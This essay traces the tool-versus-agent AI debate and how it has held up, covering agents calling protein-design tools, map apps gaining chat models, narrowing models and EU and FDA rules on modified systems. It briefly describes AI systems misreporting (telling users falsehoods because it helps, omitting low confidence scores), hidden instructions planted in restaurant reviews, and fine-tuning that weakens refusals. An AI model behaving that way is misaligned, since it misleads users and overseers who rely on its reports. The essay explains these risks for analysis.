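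## When a specialised tool becomes part of an agent

A route planner normally gives its result to a person, who can ignore it. When an agent calls the same planner, it still finds the fastest route on its map, but a car may set off before anyone looks at the route. People argued about whether tools would end up inside agents well before anyone could build a general-purpose agent.

### The dispute over tool AI

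Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky's criticism in June 2012. Karnofsky wanted a generally intelligent system to work like Google Maps, calculating the best action and reporting it. Yudkowsky thought the word "report" obscured much of the difficulty, because a programmer has to define precisely what makes a report good.

Suppose the system scores its reports by how accurate the user's beliefs turn out to be. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that death is near and certain. The patient loses hope and dies. The reply was accurate, and it met the literal request because the disease is gone and the patient spent nothing on treatment. If the system instead scores its reports by how well things turn out, it may tell the user something false because it helps.

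Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the advice. A planner might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no doctor could tell by reading it whether the protein would fold as promised. The advice would also depend on how the planner searches, since no general planner can compare every possible action. For example, weighted A* speeds up the route-finding method A* by multiplying the estimate of the remaining time by a factor such as 1.5. It then guarantees only that the route takes at most 1.5 times as long as the best one.

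Karnofsky expected most software to make suggestions, as Google Maps does. Yudkowsky replied that most software simply acts. For example, a car's computer adjusts the fuel mixture without the driver's approval. People mainly notice the small part of software that interacts with them.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues that agents will beat tools commercially and will also become more intelligent. The commercial argument relies on Amdahl's law, which implies that if human approval takes up a fraction h of a job's time, speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/h times as fast. For example, if a trade takes five seconds of computing and five seconds of human approval, faster computing can at most double its speed.

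Branwen illustrates what happens next with "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of engines. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose from the engine's suggestions. From around 2007, wins increasingly came from exploiting opponents' human errors, including clicks on the wrong square.

The less familiar argument is that agents can be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect and so learn more efficiently. For example, suppose a laboratory wants to know at which of 1,000 temperatures a material melts. A system that picks each test after seeing the last result can halve the range every time and finish in ten tests. One that has to fix its tests in advance needs 999 to be sure of the answer. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it should never do worse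 than a tool if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

That last step shows only that an agent could match a tool. A buyer also cares what happens when the agent wrongly decides to act, and the comparison leaves out what it would take to find out.

### Drexler's alternative

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler instead describes advanced AI as a large collection of services that each do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a component. One service would develop new services. Together they could do anything a general agent could, so the agent would be one optional product among many, with "no compelling value" of its own.

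Translation is Drexler's main example of how much a bounded service can know. A good translator needs broad knowledge of the world but uses it only to produce the translation. To address manipulative advice, Drexler suggests that developers have a system predict what would happen if the client took each option, and score it on those predictions rather than on whether the client accepts them. He concedes that competition may still favour advisers whose messages please people.

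Drexler argues that competition gives people less reason to hand strategic decisions to software than tactical ones. A trading firm or an army may have to let software make split-second choices, because it would otherwise lose to a faster rival. Strategic decisions leave people time to compare advice, and mistakes do more damage.

### How the predictions have held up

None of the three described what companies built first. For several years the most capable systems were chatbots, which had very broad abilities but hardly acted at all. They learned most of what they knew from text they had no part in choosing, which counts against Branwen's claim that the best learners need to act. Developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from the results. Models gain much of their skill in programming and science this way, so Branwen was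 right that acting would add something.

The commercial prediction has held in some markets. Waymo's passengers want to be driven to the airport rather than given directions, and programmers have taken up agents that write and run code. Consumers have been much slower to adopt agents that run errands for them. Biologists still use AlphaFold as a tool because all they want from it is a predicted protein structure.

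Drexler expected many specialised systems, but general models now translate, summarise and write code. In 2023 he acknowledged that language models made general agents easier to build than his report had assumed, and that people would probably build them, but he still saw no persuasive argument that one powerful agent was worth more than a set of services. The report's architecture has held up better than its forecast of the components, since many agents now consist of a general model that hands parts of a job to specialised programs.

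Yudkowsky's problem with "report" also looks different now. Nobody had to write the formula for explaining things to people, because language models learned to do it from human writing and ratings. But raters can reward an explanation that merely sounds right, so a milder form of the problem remains.

### When an agent calls a specialised tool

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a system can take directions from another AI system as well as from a person. A structure predictor inside a research agent does this. Its own generality and autonomy remain low, but it receives instructions from a model and returns its answers to one.

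Biology has several recent examples. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* describes a 2026 model for biological research that can use more than 50 scientific tools and data sources through a plug-in for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. General-purpose models do similar work. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model excelled at running protein-design workflows and reproducing published biological AI tools. OpenAI had switched off its filters for hazardous biology requests so that the testers could see what the model could do.

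If an agent can rebuild a published program from its description, removing the program from the agent's list of tools may only delay the agent. An operator who wants to limit the agent would also have to restrict what code it can run and how much computing power it can use.

A specialised tool can lose some of its safeguards when it becomes part of an agent. AlphaFold attaches confidence scores to every prediction, and a careful biologist reads them. An agent may report that "the drug fits the pocket between the two domains" and leave out the low score showing that the domains' relative position is a guess. Developers can prevent this with ordinary code that always shows the scores or stops the process when they are too low.

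### When a specialised product gains a general model

Map apps have moved in the opposite direction, adding a general-purpose model to a specialised tool. In November 2025 Google announced that drivers could talk to Gemini, its general-purpose model, while navigating with Google Maps, though a route planner still works out the route. In Google's example, a driver asks for a cheap restaurant with vegan options along the route, asks about parking there, and then adds football practice to a calendar.

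Before the change, a driver typed in a destination and the program searched a graph for a route. Now a language model interprets a spoken request, and only part of its answer can be proved correct. A checker can prove that a route is the fastest on the map, but not that a restaurant is the best cheap one. Access to the calendar is a more fundamental change, because the app can now alter a record unrelated to driving. A user who has trusted the app's directions for ten years may reasonably, but wrongly, extend that trust to everything else it does.

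### When a general model takes over specialist work

In the third kind of movement, the general model does the specialised job itself, so two products don't need to be connected. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that GPT-6 models can design proteins using reasoning and code. People had previously done this with models trained specifically on proteins, such as RFdiffusion.

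One task was to design small proteins that attach to a chosen target. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2 began one design by proposing two ways the protein might touch IL-7Rα, a receptor on immune cells. It then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support those contacts. Specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences for GPT-6.2's designs and selected candidates for laboratory testing. Of the 322 tested, 35 showed signs of binding. Each of the five targets had at least one success.

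| Test | GPT-6 family | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Small binding proteins, in the laboratory | 10.9% bound (GPT-6.2, with specialised help) | 19% in the original RFdiffusion paper |
| Building a protein around a given feature, by computer | 43.7% met the criteria (newest internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Placing small molecules on proteins, by computer | About 93% correct (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
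| Redesigned binding loops in six small antibodies, in the laboratory | 128 of 182 bound, or 70% | No comparison reported |
| Redesigned pieces of five antibody drugs, in the laboratory | 179 of 272 still bound, or 66% | No comparison reported |

The 10.9% rate comes from 322 designs, which gives it an uncertainty range of about 8% to 15%, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap from RFdiffusion's 19%. But the two experiments shared only three of their five targets and selected candidates differently, so the comparison is rough. On the computer test of building around a feature, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, and only OpenAI's internal model beat RFdiffusion. The rates in the last two rows are high because those antibodies already bound their targets, which made the task easier.

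金融界's *OpenAI称GPT-6无需专用生物模型可设计蛋白质结构，但筛选仍依赖专用模型* (2026) lists Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, which both predict structures, among the specialised models that screened the candidates. An invented example shows how much screening can contribute. Suppose a general model proposes 10,000 proteins, of which 1% would bind. A screening model passes 90% of the binders, which is 90 proteins, and 5% of the rest, which is 495. About 15% of the 585 proteins sent to the laboratory then bind, compared with 1% of the original proposals, although the screening has not changed any of the designs.

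OpenAI's 10.9% is therefore a result for the whole combination. To find GPT-6.2's own contribution, researchers would have to test a random sample of its designs without screening, or put another system's designs through the same screening. The results do show that a general model can now do the creative part of a job that recently needed a specialised model. A laboratory that tests the proteins before relying on them has little need to know how much each component contributed.

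### One request, from email to payment

A traveller tells an agent, "Get me to the airport for my flight on Friday". The agent can read the traveller's email, call a route planner, order a car and pay for it.

| Step | What makes the decision | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flight | Language model reading email | The airline's current booking record |
| Decide when to arrive | Language model | The traveller, who knows how much risk is acceptable |
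| Choose the destination on the map | Language model and address search | Code that compares it with the airport on the ticket |
| Find the fastest route | Route planner | A short program, completely, for the stored travel times |
| Choose a car and fare | Language model | Partly, a price limit |
| Pay | Payment software, on the model's instruction | A spending limit and a log |

Suppose the airline has moved the flight from Gatwick to Heathrow, but the agent reads the older of two emails and asks for a route to Gatwick. The planner returns the fastest route, and a checker confirms that no faster one exists. The car costs £70, which is under the traveller's £100 limit, so the payment goes through. The traveller misses the flight even though every conventional program has worked correctly.

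The proof is still useful. A language model that made up directions from memory could get both the destination and the route wrong, and calling a planner removes the risk of a wrong route. The developer can remove other risks in the same way, for instance by having ordinary code look up the airport in the airline's records and refuse to order a car to anywhere else. Each check like this turns a decision the model makes freely into one with a definite right answer.

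The arrival time can't be handled this way. If leaving half an hour earlier cuts the chance of missing the flight from 4% to 1%, and a missed flight costs £400, leaving earlier saves an average of 3% of £400, or £12. That is worthwhile for a traveller who values half an hour at less than £12. The agent can do this calculation, but it has to guess what the traveller's time is worth. The calculation would also be different for someone flying to a funeral, who would lose more than money by missing the flight.

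The simplest protection is to show the traveller the flight, airport, pick-up time and price before paying. For that step the agent becomes a tool again, and the traveller might catch the mistake on seeing "Gatwick". But this check adds the delay that Branwen predicted people would want to remove.

### Making a narrow model from a general one

Developers can also try to turn a general model into a narrow one. A narrow model is cheaper to run, and if it really lacks other abilities, nobody can misuse them. Eric Michaud, Asher Parker-Sartori and Max Tegmark investigated how to narrow models in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025).

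They began with the most obvious method, training a small network only on the task it will perform. Their experiments used parity problems, in which a network receives a string of ones and zeros and must classify whether certain positions contain an odd number of ones, without being given those positions. Some problems combined simpler ones, so solving the simpler problems helped with the combined one.

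Training on the parts helps because it leaves far fewer possibilities to search. If the answer depends on 6 of 64 positions, there are about 75 million possible sets of six, and knowing five of them is no better than guessing. If a network is also trained on two simpler problems, each using three of those six positions, it has only 41,664 possible sets to consider for each and can then combine the two answers. Michaud and colleagues found that networks trained on the wider mix learned the combined skill much faster, and that narrow training sometimes failed where broad training worked.

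This is a problem for proposals to replace general models with ones that are specialised from the start. A good legal assistant may need to learn arithmetic, geography and ordinary conversation before it can understand a contract. The experiments used parity problems, which are artificial, so they cannot show how often such broad training is needed in practice, but AlphaFold shows that at least some difficult scientific tasks do not need it.

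The alternative is to train a broad model first and then narrow its abilities. In pruning, developers delete parts of the network that the chosen task does not need. In distillation, they train a second model on the large model's answers for that task alone. Michaud and colleagues tried to isolate skills in language models and in networks that read handwritten digits, and found that a skill is often not confined to a separate part that developers can cleanly keep or remove. Pruning could still outperform distillation. They also added a penalty during training that pushed the wanted skill into fewer parts, which made the rest easier to delete.

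Because skills overlap, a developer who prunes a model still has to test whether unwanted abilities remain and whether a little extra training would restore them.

Many companies do something much simpler and instruct a general model to stick to one subject. A travel company might tell its chatbot to discuss only routes and timetables. The chatbot's intended use is narrow, but it keeps the model's general abilities, so it can still write a poem or a computer program if a user finds wording that gets past the instruction. If the chatbot reads restaurant reviews, a hostile reviewer could also hide new instructions in one.

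Restricting the output with ordinary code works better. Suppose a program sends scanned documents to a language model and accepts only "passport", "itinerary" or "other" as a reply. Whatever the model produces, the system can only sort documents into those three categories. It is a narrow system with a general-purpose model inside it. It may still sort badly, and an operator who removes the filter immediately has a general-purpose model again.

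### Which changes count under the law

A product can change a great deal after a regulator or its developer classifies it. Three existing rules require someone to reassess the product, each after a different kind of event.

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act deals mainly with companies that change someone else's system. A company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a "substantial modification" to one, or changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not plan for it and it affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements, or changes the purpose the provider had assessed. The system needs a new assessment after such a change even if the original provider makes it.

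The original provider normally has to give the new one information and technical access, unless it clearly stated in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The supplier of a component for a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the provider covering the information and help the provider needs, although most free and open-source tools are exempt.

Under the European Commission's separate test for general-purpose models, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical guide, the Commission looks for a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

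Few companies come near this threshold. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning all the model's parameters on a billion tokens of legal text takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is one five-thousandth of the threshold. If a company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model. The European Commission says that few modifications may currently qualify and expects the number to grow.

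A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the company, as the new provider, must also notify the Commission and take on the heavier safety duties, because the original developer could not have foreseen what such a large modification would do.

The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would treat large models more strictly. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters, because a developer can weaken a model's refusals with fine-tuning that takes far less than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

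Under a law passed in December 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

The maker of an app that examines photographs of moles might plan to retrain it every three months and release each new version only if it catches at least 95% of the cancers in a fixed set of images. Retraining under this plan would be routine, but letting the app cancel a patient's appointment when a mole looks harmless would fall outside it. The maker would have to work out whether that change could significantly affect the app's safety or effectiveness and, if so, apply to the FDA again.

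The three rules give very different answers when someone connects an existing system to a new tool.

| New connection | AI Act | Commission's test for modified models | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shopping agent gets access to a bank account | Probably no new duties, since shopping is not a listed use | Not triggered | Not a medical device |
| A recruitment agency connects a general agent to its applicant files to shortlist people | Article 25 applies because the purpose is now high-risk | Not triggered | Not a medical device |
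| A high-risk program that ranks applicants can now email rejections itself | Probably a substantial modification, because it weakens human oversight | Not triggered | Not a medical device |
| The mole app can now cancel appointments | Possibly a substantial modification, if the app is high-risk | Not triggered | The maker must assess the change and may need to apply again |

Connecting a tool is never enough to meet the Commission's test, because it involves no training. The FDA's rules are the most likely to apply to a connection, but only in a medical device. Article 25 falls between the two. The recruitment agency's duty under it comes from deciding to shortlist people, and the agency could have connected the same files months earlier for payroll without triggering that duty.

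The shopping agent in the first row gains the power to spend its user's savings, which changes how much money a mistake could lose by more than a year of retraining might. None of the three rules would require its provider to request a new assessment.
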